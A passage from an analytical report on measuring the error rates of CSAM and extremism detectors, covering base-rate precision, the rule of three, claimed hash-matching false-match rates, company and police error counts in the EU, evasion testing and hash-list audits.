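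Testers should report error rates separately for each language and type of content, because an average can hide poor performance on one of them. Van Ginkel and colleagues noticed that the Dutch far-right users in their sample seldom used the well-known English slogans, so a detector trained only on these would do badly on Dutch posts. They also classed 34% of the posts from far-right accounts as implicit extremist content, against 12% of those from Islamist accounts. They suspected that platforms' moderation is better trained on Islamist material, although Islamist users may be more careful about what they post. For CSAM classifiers, testers should also report errors by the age, sex and skin colour of the people shown. A model that misjudges the age of young adults from one ethnic group would flag their lawful pictures more often, but the overall error rate might barely change.

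### A billion items a day

Suppose a detector with 94% recall and a false positive rate of 0.005% scans a billion items a day. Its precision is rp / (rp + f(1 − p)), where r is recall, f is the false positive rate and p is the prevalence of illegal content. The table applies this formula to four prevalences.

| Prevalence | Illegal items | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
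| 1 in 24 million | 42 | 39 | about 50,000 | 0.08% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 940 | about 50,000 | 1.8% |
| 2.7 in a million | 2,700 | 2,538 | about 50,000 | 4.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 94,000 | about 50,000 | 65% |

The detector is the same in every row. The number of false flags hardly changes because almost all of the billion items are lawful in each case, so precision depends on how many items are illegal. Precision reaches 50% when about one item in 19,000 is illegal.

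Two of the prevalences come from real services. In 2024 Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide and identified over 26,000 as CSAM, or 2.7 in a million, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025). LinkedIn scanned more than 24 million images and videos from the EU and found one item of CSAM. Both companies could count only what their detectors caught, so the true prevalence is higher by an unknown amount. Prevalence can also be far higher on other services. Image Intercept's one match in 770 files suggests that it is well above one in 10,000 on some small websites.

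At a rate of one in a million, moderators would have 50,940 flags to check each day. At one minute each, this would take 849 hours, or about 106 eight-hour shifts. A large platform could pay for this, but a police unit that received the flags unchecked could not handle them. The Internet Society's *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024) argues that a scanning system should not count as technically feasible if it produces more errors than law enforcement can process.

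The assumed rates are those the Home Office claimed for its 2018 tool, whose "99.995% accuracy" was really the true negative rate. Accuracy usually counts missed videos as errors too, and the tool missed 6% of the propaganda. For its overall error rate to be 0.005%, propaganda could have made up no more than one in 1,200 of the test videos.

At a prevalence of one in a million, the detector in the table makes 50,060 mistakes a day, 50,000 of them false flags and 60 of them misses. Software that never flags anything makes only 1,000, so it would again be more accurate.

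Because the 0.005% was measured on random videos, the precision of such a tool on a platform with a lot of war footage could well be lower than the table shows.

### How many lawful items a test needs

A detector that flags none of 10,000 lawful items may still have a false positive rate above zero. If the true rate is q, the chance of no flags on n independent lawful items is (1 − q)ⁿ. Solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 for q gives the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence. For small rates this limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A test with no flags on 10,000 lawful items therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. Showing that it is at most one in a million takes about 3 million lawful items with no flags.

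The upper bound on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n if the detector makes one error in the test and about 7.8/n if it makes three. A tester who must show that the rate is below one in a million, and who expects a few errors, would therefore need about 8 million items.

A scanning order for a large service would call for a false positive rate of roughly one in a million. If one item in a million is illegal, a detector with 94% recall needs a false positive rate just below one in a million for half of its flags to be right. Testing for such a rate takes a large sample, but a government or a big platform could do it. To show that rate for each of ten languages as well, the authority would need 3 million clean items in each language.

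The test items have to be independent and resemble what the detector will scan. Twenty frames from the same birthday party are little more informative than one. Somebody also has to check every flag, because if one upload in a million is illegal, 3 million random uploads will include about three illegal ones, and flagging those is not an error.

### One in a trillion

Published error rates for hash matching are far lower than any of these. The most famous is one in a trillion, which people quote for two different systems.

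Steinebach reports that a study of PhotoDNA by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children claimed fewer than one false positive in a trillion and a false negative rate below 2%. He adds that most such studies are unpublished. He calls the false positive rate "perhaps unrealistically" low and thinks it may mix evaluation results with mathematical assumptions.

Two other figures circulate for the same software. Farid (2019), who helped to create PhotoDNA, told the US Congress that its expected error rate was about one in 50 billion. He contrasted this with a Facebook classifier that distinguished pictures of broccoli from marijuana with 91% accuracy. In 2023 the European Commission repeated Farid's figure as an estimate "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, traced it to his testimony, which does not explain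 how he arrived at it. The figure may have started as a target. In the SafeToNet Foundation's *Digital Crime Scenes* (2021), an interviewer speaking to Farid recalled it as one of the requirements for such a tool, along with a speed of under two milliseconds per image. ICMEC, the International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children, has given the other figure, one in 10 billion.

The rule of three gives the size of test needed to support each of these claims. The last column assumes testers could check lawful items as fast as Microsoft scanned content in 2024.

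| Claimed false positive rate | Clean lawful items needed | Time at Microsoft's 2024 volume |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (Home Office) | 60,000 | 3 minutes |
| One in a million | 3 million | under 3 hours |
| One in 10 billion (ICMEC) | 30 billion | 3 years |
| One in 50 billion (Farid) | 150 billion | 16 years |
| One in a trillion | 3 trillion | 312 years |

Nobody has tested 3 trillion photographs, so the figure must rest partly on a calculation. It might also count comparisons instead of photographs. A platform with a list of nine million hashes compares each upload with every hash, so one false match per trillion comparisons could mean nine in every million uploads, or 9,000 a day on a service that receives a billion images a day. One false match per trillion uploads would mean about one every three years on the same service. It is unclear from the quoted claims which measure is meant. A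 claim about comparisons could at least be tested, since checking 334,000 lawful images against a list of that size produces 3 trillion comparisons, although the comparisons would not be independent.

Apple published the basis for its own figure of one in a trillion. In a test of 100 million photographs, its perceptual hash, NeuralHash, wrongly matched three. Apple also tested about 500,000 pornographic pictures and got no false matches. It then assumed a much higher false-match rate of one in a million and decided that nobody would look at an account until at least 30 of its pictures had matched. Apple calculated that an innocent account would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching 30 matches.

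The one-in-a-trillion figure refers to accounts, and nobody measured it. The arithmetic is sound if false matches are independent. At one false match in a million, a library would need more than five million photographs before the chance of 30 false matches rose to one in a trillion. The assumed rate looks cautious for ordinary photographs, since three errors in 100 million put the upper bound at about one in 13 million. The pornography test was too small to support the assumed rate, because finding no false matches in 500,000 pictures shows only that the rate is below six in a million. Even at six in a million, the chance of 30 false matches in a library of 900,000 such pictures would be under one in a trillion.

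The assumption that false matches are independent is weak, because people take many pictures of the same scene. If one of them happens to match an entry on the list, the others probably will too. Apple's safety margin covers only the error rate for single images, not the clustering of false matches. Apple's staff were to check the matches before an account was reported, and that check would have protected an innocent user better than the calculation.

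Read cautiously, the evidence suggests that hash matching makes few false matches, but nobody seems to have shown how few. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel know of no independent and rigorous evaluation that confirms the quoted rates, and conclude that large-scale use would produce a substantial number of false matches even if nobody tampered with an image. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection replies to such warnings that critics said the same about PhotoDNA years ago and "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized". Sexton (2026), in *Separating fact from fiction*, also stresses that detection tools are neither new nor experimental.

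They are right that long use is some evidence of a low error rate, since a detector that was wrong once in 1,000 images would have overwhelmed its users. But long use can't distinguish between very low rates. At one error in a million, Microsoft's 9.6 billion items would have produced about 26 false matches a day, which moderators could have dismissed without anyone outside the company noticing. At one in a trillion, there would have been about one false match in a century. A court deciding how much weight to give a single match needs to know which rate is closer to the true one.

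### Material that nobody has seen before

The Internet Society notes that error rates rise with classifiers that look for new abuse images, and rise again with software that looks for grooming in conversations. Vera Wilde goes further in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, objecting that nobody can establish the error rate for new material in advance.

Wilde separates this problem from the question of who gets scanned. Scanning everyone instead of suspects lowers the prevalence of illegal content in what is scanned and produces many more false alarms, but better models, higher thresholds and more reviewers can reduce the damage. For unseen material, more research cannot supply the correct answers needed to check a detector. Wilde therefore objects that the European Commission's proposal uses the same sentence about reliability for known material, new material and grooming.

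There is statistical support for this. In 1953 the British mathematician I. J. Good published a method, developed with Alan Turing, for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies and 50 species appear only once among them. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to an unseen species is then about 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The method does not show what the unseen species look like. It also assumes that the population stays the same, but Wilde points out that criminals change their behaviour to avoid detection.

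But the same method could help a tester. Suppose police sorted their collection into kinds of material and used the method to estimate that 5% of the material in circulation belongs to kinds they have never seen. A classifier that finds 94% of the material of familiar kinds and none of the rest would still have a recall of 89%. That would be a useful lower limit until offenders changed the mix of material, so the argument depends on how fast they do that, which can be measured.

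An authority can estimate how quickly a classifier goes out of date by freezing it and testing it on material that police find later. Recall might be 94% on pictures from the month of the freeze, for example, and 85% on pictures from a year afterwards. Ofcom's proposal to test on data collected after a product's submission would allow such a test. The test under-represents abuse images that software misses, because police are less likely to have found them.

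Reviewers could also check a sample of the items the classifier flagged and a sample of those it passed. The flagged sample gives precision directly, but the other gives only a weak bound on recall because missed items are so rare. In the example of a billion items with 1,000 illegal ones, the detector misses 60, or about one in every 17 million items it passes. A reviewer who checked a million random unflagged items would most likely find nothing illegal. By the rule of three, that result would be consistent with up to 3,000 missed items, and so with a recall as low as 24%. Reviewers would do better to concentrate on items that scored just below the threshold, but a truly unfamiliar picture may have a very low score, and then they would miss it too.

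Wilde is mostly right about recall. A test before deployment can show how well a classifier finds the kinds of material that police knew about on a certain date, but any broader claim about its recall is a guess.

The argument is much weaker for false positives, which are lawful items that the software flags. Reviewers can label plenty of lawful items to test the software on. The false positive rates of 5 to 7% that Wilde cites from the prosecutors at ZAC NRW were measured on files that people had reviewed. Ordinary uploads do change over time, as fashions and cameras do, but the people who post them aren't trying to defeat the test. So an authority can state a false positive rate for a new-material classifier in advance, with an upper bound, and should have to do so. Wilde's article itself asks for a credible validation plan before anyone deploys such detection, which makes sense only if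 some validation is possible.

The best way to get that rate is a trial on the service itself. The classifier scans real uploads, reviewers check its flags, and no flag by itself leads to a removal, a suspension or a report. Test sets can only imitate a platform's traffic. According to Ofcom's *Annex 7 summary of consultation responses*, X asked for continuous evaluation on its own service instead of a hypothetical one. The National Crime Agency wanted detectors to adapt as offenders change their methods, which would mean repeating the trial after each update.

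Such a trial will have some consequences. When a reviewer in Britain confirms that a flagged picture shows a child's abuse, the platform has to report it, as it should. People whose lawful pictures the software flags should lose nothing during the trial except some privacy, since strangers will look at those pictures. That loss is small for public posts. For private messages, however, the trial would already be the suspicionless scanning that opponents want to prevent, and legislators would have to decide whether to allow it before they knew the error rate it was meant to measure.

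## False alarms recorded in use

Once a detector is running, companies count the flags that their reviewers reject and the pictures that they restore on appeal, and police count the reports that they can't use. These counts come from real uploads, but each misses some kinds of mistake. The published percentages range from 0% to 80%, mostly because they measure different things.

### Five kinds of error

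An innocent person can become the subject of a report in five ways, and a different party can prevent a repeat each time.

| Error | What goes wrong | Who can prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong match | The software matches a lawful picture with a listed one that it only resembles | Whoever sets the matching threshold |
| Wrong list entry | The match is right, but the listed picture is lawful | The keeper of the hash list |
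| Wrong classifier score | A classifier scores a lawful file above the threshold | The developer, or whoever sets the threshold |
| Lawful in that country or context | The software finds the kind of picture it looks for, but local law permits it or the circumstances make it innocent | Reviewers who know the law and the circumstances |
| Hijacked account | The material is illegal, but an intruder posted it | The platform's security staff |

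Even a perfect detector would report hijacked accounts and pictures that only local law permits. Most published counts mix several of these errors together.

### What companies told the Commission

The EU law that permits voluntary scanning of private messages requires companies to report their errors every year. The European Commission summarised these reports in two documents, both titled *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*. The first (2023) covers 2021 and 2022, and the second (2025) covers 2023 and 2024. Google, LinkedIn, Meta and Microsoft reported for all four years, X only for the first two, and Yubo, a French social app for young people, only for the last two.

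| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What counted as an error | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 18 of 1,576 (1.14%) | 10 of 1,834 (0.54%) | A hash match that a reviewer did not confirm | All items flagged by hash matching |
| Meta | 11,600 of 3.6 million (0.32%) | 1,800 of 1.5 million (0.12%) | An item restored after an appeal | All items Meta acted on |
| LinkedIn | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 | An account restriction reversed | Appeals |
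| Yubo | 20% | 13% | A flagged case in which moderators took no action | All flagged cases |
| Microsoft | No ratio | No ratio | | |

Google's and Yubo's percentages are the share of flags that were wrong, or 100% minus precision. Meta's is the share of its own decisions that it later reversed. None of these is a false positive rate, which requires the number of lawful items scanned, and the three companies did not report how much they scanned. LinkedIn and Microsoft disclosed their scanning volumes but had no usable count of errors, so nobody can calculate a meaningful false positive rate for any of the five companies.

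Counting only successful appeals misses errors that nobody appealed. In 2023, users appealed against Meta's action on about 254,500 items and won 11,600 of those appeals, or 4.6%. If Meta's other decisions that year were as likely to be wrong, it made about 164,000 errors instead of 11,600. The true number is probably in between, since people whose pictures were lawful have more reason to appeal than people who knew theirs were not. But some innocent users give up or never understand what they are accused of, so the 0.32% error rate is better read as a minimum.

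The error rate in LinkedIn's first report depends heavily on the measure used. For the second half of 2021 it gave a rate of 0%, because nobody appealed. In the same months its reviewers examined 75 files from the EU as potential CSAM and confirmed 31. If software had flagged all 75, LinkedIn could just as truthfully have reported that 59% of its flags were wrong, by Google's method of counting. The sample is tiny, and the reviewers caught those mistakes before they harmed anyone. LinkedIn did not give counts of examined and confirmed files for 2022. Its 0% for 2024 is zero divided by zero, although the Commission's report records one complaint from a LinkedIn user that year.

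Google's figures are also hard to reconcile. Its reviewers rejected ten hash matches in 2024, but it restored 19 accounts on appeal. Google may have suspended some of those accounts before 2024, or a classifier may have flagged them, and the published ratio covers only hash matching. Microsoft recorded reversals for 34 items although no user had appealed, and said its data were insufficient to calculate an error rate.

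Yubo's percentages are the highest because they cover new material and grooming, which are the hardest to detect. About one in eight of its flags was wrong in 2024, which is quite good for software that reads conversations, provided that a moderator sees every flag. The Commission also repeats a claim by the child protection organisation Thorn that its classifier can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Both numbers can be true only if at least 9% of the items scanned are illegal, which may be the case in a test set but not on an ordinary social network.

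In 2025 the Commission concluded that reviewers overwhelmingly confirm what the software flags. This is right for known material on Google's services, where reviewers confirmed 3,382 of 3,410 matches over two years. The other 28 could be wrong matches or wrong list entries, and Google did not separate the two. The conclusion is much less secure for Meta, which accounts for nearly all of the material in the Commission's report, because Meta did not say how many flags its reviewers rejected.

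The law requires companies to report errors separately for each technology, but every company gave one combined figure. The Commission adopted a standard reporting form in November 2024, but the companies did not use it, arguing that it had arrived too late in the reporting period.

### A photograph for the doctor

These counts rely on reviewers' verdicts or the outcomes of appeals being correct. In the best-known case of a wrong accusation, which Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in August 2022, both were wrong.

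In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom Hill called Mark, noticed that his young son's penis was swollen. A nurse asked the family to send photographs before a video consultation, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone automatically copied the pictures to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them. Two days after he took them, Google closed his account, and he lost his email, contacts, years of family photographs and phone number.

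Google also reported him to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. San Francisco police obtained warrants for his searches, messages, location history and files, and the investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. Google had rejected Mark's appeal, and it still refused to restore his account after the police cleared him. Hill also found a father in Texas who had a similar experience after photographing his son for a doctor.

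Whether the classifier scored the picture wrongly is debatable. The photograph did show a naked child's genitals, and nothing in the image showed the nurse's request that made it innocent. It is best counted as lawful in its context. A lower score might have spared Mark, but it could also have let through an abuse picture that looked the same. Google's reviewer could have asked about the circumstances, but apparently nobody did.

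The case would have lowered the error rates that companies report, because it would have counted as a correct flag. A reviewer confirmed the flag and Google refused the appeal, so the case would not have appeared among rejected flags or reversals. Only the police file recorded the mistake, and none of the ratios that companies sent to the Commission draws on police files.

### What police in Germany, Switzerland and Ireland counted

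American companies send their reports to NCMEC, which passes them to the police in the user's country. In Germany they go to the federal criminal police, the BKA. According to a chart published by the BKA, staff first decide whether the report is criminally relevant, then look for the responsible local force and for leads that could start an investigation, and finally pass the case on.

The number of reports rose from 55,635 in 2020 to 205,728 in 2024. Of the 2024 reports, 106,353 (51.7%) were criminally relevant under German law, according to a joint press release by the interior ministry, the federal police and the government's commissioner on child sexual abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). The remaining 99,375 were not. For 2023, a parliamentary paper, Bundestag (2025), gives 89,336 relevant reports and describes the share in both years as slightly more than half. But the BKA received 180,287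 reports in 2023, so the share that year was 49.6%.

The share of relevant reports may have been higher before. The Commission's 2023 report puts the number of reports the BKA received in 2022 at 89,844, but Germany later gave a total of 136,437 for that year. If the smaller number counts only relevant reports, which seems likely, that share fell from 66% to about half in one year.

According to the latest figures, from June 2026, the BKA was receiving more than 500 reports a day from the United States, and about half were not criminally relevant (Meister, 2026, *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*). The EU law on voluntary scanning had lapsed on 3 April, before the EU revived it. The BKA had warned that reports would fall drastically, but they fell only slightly, within the usual fluctuations. Meister concludes that the law is unnecessary. The figures support only a narrower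 conclusion, because Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would keep scanning on other legal grounds.

Campaigners against scanning often quote the Swiss federal police as finding 80% of reports criminally irrelevant. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, has done much to spread the figure. People usually quote it without a year or a total, so it is hard to tell what it measures. Switzerland is outside the EU and doesn't appear in the Commission's tables.

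Ireland's figures are more informative, though old. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, obtained a breakdown of the 4,192 reports that NCMEC sent Irish police in 2020. The police confirmed 852 of them (20.3%) as CSAM and classed 471 (11.2%) as false positives, including pictures of children playing on a beach. About two thirds fell into neither group. The same data therefore support both a critic's claim that 80% of the reports were not confirmed and a supporter's claim that 11% were false alarms. By 2024 the number of reports had grown to 13,334, according to the European Commission, which has no breakdown of them.

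Comparing countries is even harder. In 2022 Denmark opened 2,474 cases from 7,556 reports. In 2024 it received more reports, 10,918, but opened fewer cases, 2,097. Latvia leaves out reports that did not lead to criminal proceedings, so it counted 30 reports in 2024, while NCMEC recorded 6,618 for the country. A false alarm rate calculated from the Latvian figures would therefore be zero.

### Why "not criminally relevant" is not a false positive rate

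Meister's article and Donata Vogtschmidt, the Left Party MP who asked the government for the numbers, both call the irrelevant half of the German reports false reports. But the figures don't show that the detectors are wrong half the time, or that they flag half of all lawful pictures.

The German percentage is a share of the reports that reached the police, not of the lawful items scanned. If all 99,375 irrelevant reports of 2024 had come from detector errors, with one picture in each, and the companies had scanned ten billion lawful items from German users, the false positive rate would have been about one in 100,000.

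The percentage is also not a good measure of precision. A report concerns an account and may contain several files. In 2024, NCMEC's roughly 950,000 reports about the EU contained 2.65 million files. A company can also report something because a user complained about it, with no detector involved. The police receive only the reports that the company decided to send, so the count omits every mistake that its reviewers caught.

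Differences between American and German law may also explain some of the irrelevant reports. The companies report what appears to break American law, but the BKA applies German law, which exempts, for example, sexual pictures that teenagers make of themselves with consent and keep for personal use. An American platform may be obliged to report such a picture, so the BKA may find a report irrelevant even though the detector recognised the picture correctly. Vogtschmidt's complaint that the irrelevant reports intrude on the private lives of minors in particular would fit this explanation. The European Commission lists differing legal definitions and the lack of a common list of hashes confirmed as illegal in the EU among the reasons why human reviewers reject flagged material.

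Police may also drop a report about genuine abuse material. Member states told the Commission that some reports contained CSAM but too little information to open an investigation, and that they merged multiple reports about the same suspect. In 2022 NCMEC marked 51% of its reports as "informational" because they lacked such information or concerned pictures that had gone viral. The BKA checks relevance before it looks for leads, so missing information should not inflate the German share much, but it could explain a good part of the Irish share.

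The German percentage can also leave out errors. A report about a hijacked account probably counts as relevant because it contains illegal material, even though the account holder is innocent.

The irrelevant half of the reports still did serious harm, even if the software worked as designed. In 2024 BKA staff had to read and discard about 270 of them a day, and in each case a company had given the police a user's data over something that was not a crime in Germany.

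### The figures from North Rhine-Westphalia

In 2024, prosecutors at ZAC NRW declined to open roughly 2,300 investigations involving hijacked accounts, the largest documented group of such cases. The unit completed about 14,800 investigations in 2025, or roughly six for every one declined the year before. This ratio gives only a sense of scale, because the years differ and declining a case takes much less work than completing one. A stricter threshold would not have spared any of these account holders, but platforms might have spared some of them by checking for a recent login from an unfamiliar device before sending a report.

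The unit's 5% to 7% is a false positive rate, so it isn't comparable to Yubo's 13%, which is a share of flags. The unit's figure also doesn't come from everyday use. The prosecutors tuned the classifiers to miss little in seized evidence, and *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* describes them as research systems.

### The flood that did not come

In 2023 an international group of academics urged the EU to abandon its scanning plans, predicting that scanning a single app provider's messages would produce millions of errors every day. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, the charity that runs Project Arachnid, replied in *Claims by academic group calling for EU to abandon CSAM-blocking policies*.

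Its IT director, who wrote the reply, asked where the figure of millions came from, given the statement in the same letter that nobody had openly evaluated the technology. He also objected that the academics demanded an acceptable number of errors without naming one, and he suspected that they meant zero. He argued that police radar guns and sniffer dogs sometimes make mistakes too, and that society keeps using them but adopts procedures to protect innocent people. He added that PhotoDNA had never produced the flood of false positives once predicted for it.

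For hash matching, the records support him. Google's reviewers rejected 28 matches from EU users in two years, and even if every one of Meta's reversals was a detector error, the total is nowhere near millions a day. The academics' prediction is more plausible for classifiers. At ZAC NRW's rates, a service that carried 100 million lawful pictures a day would wrongly flag five to seven million of them. No company would choose that setting, but a stricter one would miss more abuse. The EU proposal also covers new material and grooming, so a good record with known pictures answers only part of the objection.

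The Canadian Centre's experience also comes from an easier setting. Project Arachnid searches websites and sends removal notices, so a wrong match may get someone's picture taken down, but it doesn't show a private message to the police. The procedures meant to protect innocent people did not keep the father in San Francisco from losing his account or the police from searching his data. Even a large number of false accusations could go unnoticed. If the BKA discards a report about someone, that person probably never learns that it existed, and someone whom police investigate and clear has good reasons not to talk about it.

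### Records that would settle the dispute

The companies already hold half of the necessary records. For each technology, they would need to publish how many items they scanned, how many the software flagged, how many of those a person reviewed, and how many the reviewer rejected. They should report exact matches, perceptual matches and classifier flags separately, and name the hash list behind each match, so that a wrong entry on one list would show up as a cluster of rejected matches. EU law has required error figures for each technology since 2021, so this would mostly mean enforcing an existing duty.

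When police discard a report, they could also record the reason, choosing from a short list that contains the five kinds of error, duplicates and missing information. If they then told the company and the keeper of the hash list the outcome, a case like the San Francisco father's would be counted as an error. The Irish police counted false positives separately in 2020, so this can't be very difficult.

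*Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum* (Rupp, Jünger and colleagues, 2026), a question put by AfD members of the German parliament in September 2026, asks how many of the 106,353 relevant reports of 2024 had led to investigations, searches, charges or convictions. It also asks whether a person always verifies a hash match before a prosecution. These are the right questions, but it should also have asked how many people had their homes searched and then turned out to be innocent.

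The BKA could get a first answer without a new system by sampling the reports it discards. It discards around 250 a day, so collecting 1,000 would take about four days. Two officers could independently record why each was discarded, and the resulting percentages would be accurate to about three points. If most of the 1,000 were duplicates, teenagers' own pictures and other material that American law forbids and German law allows, the Canadian Centre would be largely right about the detectors, and the reporting rules would need fixing instead. If many were beach photographs, the academics' warning would deserve much more weight than the companies' error ratios suggest.

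## Checking resistance to evasion and poisoning

The error rates given so far apply to detectors that nobody is trying to defeat. Offenders can alter their files so that a detector misses them (evasion). Someone with access to a hash list or training data could also corrupt it so that the detector misses illegal content or flags lawful content (poisoning). Published research leaves little doubt that evasion is possible. Much less is public about poisoning, and the best evidence is a single audit of an American hash list.

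### The scientists' letters

Security and privacy researchers have sent the EU a series of open letters against its scanning plans. More than 300 signed the first, in July 2023. Ylva Johansson, then the European commissioner for home affairs, replied. Two signatories, Troncoso and Preneel (2023), complained in *Commissioner Johansson's response to scientists' online privacy concerns goes after straw men* that she had rebutted statements they never made.

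A September 2025 letter drew around 400 signatures from 33 countries, according to Heise's *400 scientists speak out against chat control*. The signatories warned that criminals could manipulate AI-based detectors, so an assessor can't rely on how well a classifier scores on ordinary pictures. They also expected evasion methods to change quickly once scanning became mandatory, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*.

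The latest letter, *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), had 594 signatories from 34 countries on 1 December. They write that all widely used perceptual hashes are easy to evade, so a matching system needs a separate recall figure for deliberately altered copies. They add that attackers could use the same weaknesses to have hundreds of thousands of users falsely accused, so a person should look at the picture before a platform closes an account or reports anyone. They know of no viable alternative to these hashes.

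These researchers are well placed to judge whether someone can defeat a detector. They have less evidence about how often offenders try, and the letter cites no case of mass false accusation. Google's hash matching flagged 3,410 items from EU users in 2023 and 2024, too few for a mass false accusation to have happened there.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection answered the 2023 letter by comparing a manufactured false match to a false fire alarm. It argued that society punishes people who pull false alarms but keeps its fire departments, and that a false match takes far more effort to produce. But a false match can lead to someone losing an account and being visited by the police, whereas a false alarm wastes a fire crew's time. The comparison is a good argument for keeping detectors, provided that somebody checks each match before anyone acts on it.

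### Offenders who don't hide their copies

Evasion matters less if most offenders never attempt it. The Canadian Centre reports that it uses perceptual hashes to find and remove tens of thousands of images every day, and that it adapts when offenders change their methods. Digital Watch's *IWF challenges misconceptions about child abuse detection technologies* summarises the Internet Watch Foundation's view that matching can find known images after someone has modified them. Perceptual hashes can still match images altered by ordinary sharing but fail against someone who sets out to defeat them.

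Google has estimated that about 90% of the imagery it reports is already known, according to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*. Many people therefore share known pictures in a form that software recognises, but the estimate doesn't show what proportion of offenders do so, because Google can only report what it finds. If it reported 900 known pictures and 100 new ones, the estimate would be 90% even if offenders had altered another 900 known pictures well enough to escape detection.

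Detectors also rarely work alone. The National Crime Agency told Ofcom that in-house systems probably combine several technologies with human moderation, so a classifier may catch a copy that matching has missed. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail on the same files. If matching misses 40% of altered copies, a classifier misses half of all files, and their failures are unrelated, together they miss 20% of altered copies. If the alterations that defeat one usually defeat the other, they could miss close to 40%. Each layer also adds false alarms.

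An assessor should therefore test the whole chain as the platform runs it. The National Crime Agency made a similar suggestion to Ofcom, arguing that using several tools together could affect the results. Ofcom replied that it accredits products before it knows where anyone will use them, so it would consider the setting when deciding whether to order a service to use a detector.

### Recall against people who adapt

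A developer normally measures recall on illegal files as police or analysts found them. Some offenders on a platform will have altered theirs, so the recall there is a weighted average:

R = (1 − a) × R₀ + a × R₁

Here a is the share of illegal files that someone has deliberately altered, R₀ is recall on the other files, and R₁ is recall on the altered ones. The table uses invented figures of 98% for R₀ and 30% for R₁.

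| Share of files deliberately altered | Recall on the platform |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 25% | 81% |
| 50% | 64% |

A test on unaltered files would give 98% recall in every row, which overstates the actual recall whenever R₁ is lower than R₀ and anyone is evading the detector.

Both a and R₁ can change after the test. Offenders who lose accounts have a reason to try other methods, and methods that work will spread. The 2025 letter predicts that this will happen faster under mandatory scanning, which seems right, because offenders who can no longer move to a service that doesn't scan have more reason to alter their files. A recall figure measured under voluntary scanning may therefore be too high for the same detector under an order, and whoever supervises the detector will have to watch for a decline.

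The Canadian Centre regards this argument as fatalism. It says rules against harmful behaviour never work perfectly and are meant to make such behaviour harder. That is a fair answer to anyone who wants to abandon detection because some people evade it. Even at 64%, the detector in the table would find most of the material. But legislators weighing that benefit against scanning everybody's messages should be given the 64% detection rate rather than the 98% one.

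A count of the missed files may also understate how much they matter. If people who produce or trade abuse images are more likely than others to evade detection, the detector will catch many careless users and few of the most dangerous ones. No public figures show whether they are.

### Testing in confidence

A full report on an evasion test would help offenders, which is not a problem with ordinary accuracy tests. Google told Ofcom that giving an assessor details of its safety systems could help people evade them, and that the risk would be significantly greater if Ofcom passed the work to a third party. Google wanted any third party to prove that it could keep the information safe and had no ties to developers of detection software. Ofcom agreed that these points would matter if it appointed a third party.

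A government can reasonably keep its methods secret and still disclose whether anyone has tested a detector. An accredited laboratory with vetted staff could examine a detector in four steps.

1. The regulator fixes a minimum recall for altered files before the test begins.
2. The laboratory runs the detector on unaltered files, on files with the ordinary wear of sharing, and on files that its own staff have altered in order to defeat it.
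3. It gives the full results to the developer and the regulator, and the developer gets a fixed period to correct any weakness.
4. The laboratory tests the corrected version, partly on altered files that the developer has never seen.

Testers could do much of this checking on hash-matching software without illegal material. They can put lawful photographs on a dummy list and count how many altered copies the software still finds. Testing a classifier requires real abuse images, and the National Crime Agency asked who would supply, check and store such test sets legally.

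The public summary should name the version tested, the laboratory and the date. It should give the number of files, the time staff spent trying to defeat the detector, and whether the detector met the minimum. It is better to publish recall on altered files as one pooled figure for a whole class of detectors, because scores for each product would show offenders which one is weakest. A court or an oversight body could see the individual scores in confidence.

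The time spent trying to evade a detector matters because one that survives two days of attempts may not survive two months. The statistical bounds that work for false positives don't help here because they assume that the test items are a random sample of what the detector will meet, and a laboratory's attempts aren't a random sample of what offenders will try. If offenders are more inventive than the laboratory, recall against them will be lower than the test result.

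Britain's standards call for evidence of robustness, but Ofcom judges it on the developer's own documents and tests. Ofcom acknowledges that even if it prescribed the test data, it couldn't easily tell whether a developer had run the tests honestly. This weakens any measure of accuracy, but it is a bigger problem for evasion, because a developer gets a better score by not trying very hard to defeat its own product.

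### How a picture gets onto a hash list

An attacker poisons a detector by changing something it relies on, so an assessor has to know how an entry gets onto the list. When the IWF began its list in 2015, it took the first images from the Home Office's police database. It planned to add images its analysts had assessed from public reports, reports by companies and their own searches.

A typical entry starts with a report from the public or a police seizure. A trained reviewer judges the picture against the law, and in careful organisations one or two colleagues also judge it separately. Many hotlines treat three matching verdicts as best practice. The list's keeper then adds the picture's hash, and platforms download the updated list. They may then remove every copy without further checks, so two or three people can decide what happens to a picture on hundreds of services.

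One respondent to Ofcom's consultation cited multiple cases of wrong classifications in external hash databases, including the terrorism database of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, and asked for a transparent process for adding entries. Ofcom replied that it would consider such errors when deciding whether to issue a Technology Notice, and that a notice could require a particular database. But Ofcom accredits only the software. It declined a suggestion from Videntifier, a company that makes matching tools, that it also accredit high-quality datasets for use with them. An accredited product could therefore run on a list that no regulator has examined.

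### The audit of the American list

NCMEC had Concentrix independently audit its CSAM hash list, which Concentrix (2024) called the first audit of any such list. Nine moderators reviewed all 538,922 pictures and videos on it between 16 October and 8 December 2023. Two of them judged each item separately against the definition in US federal law.

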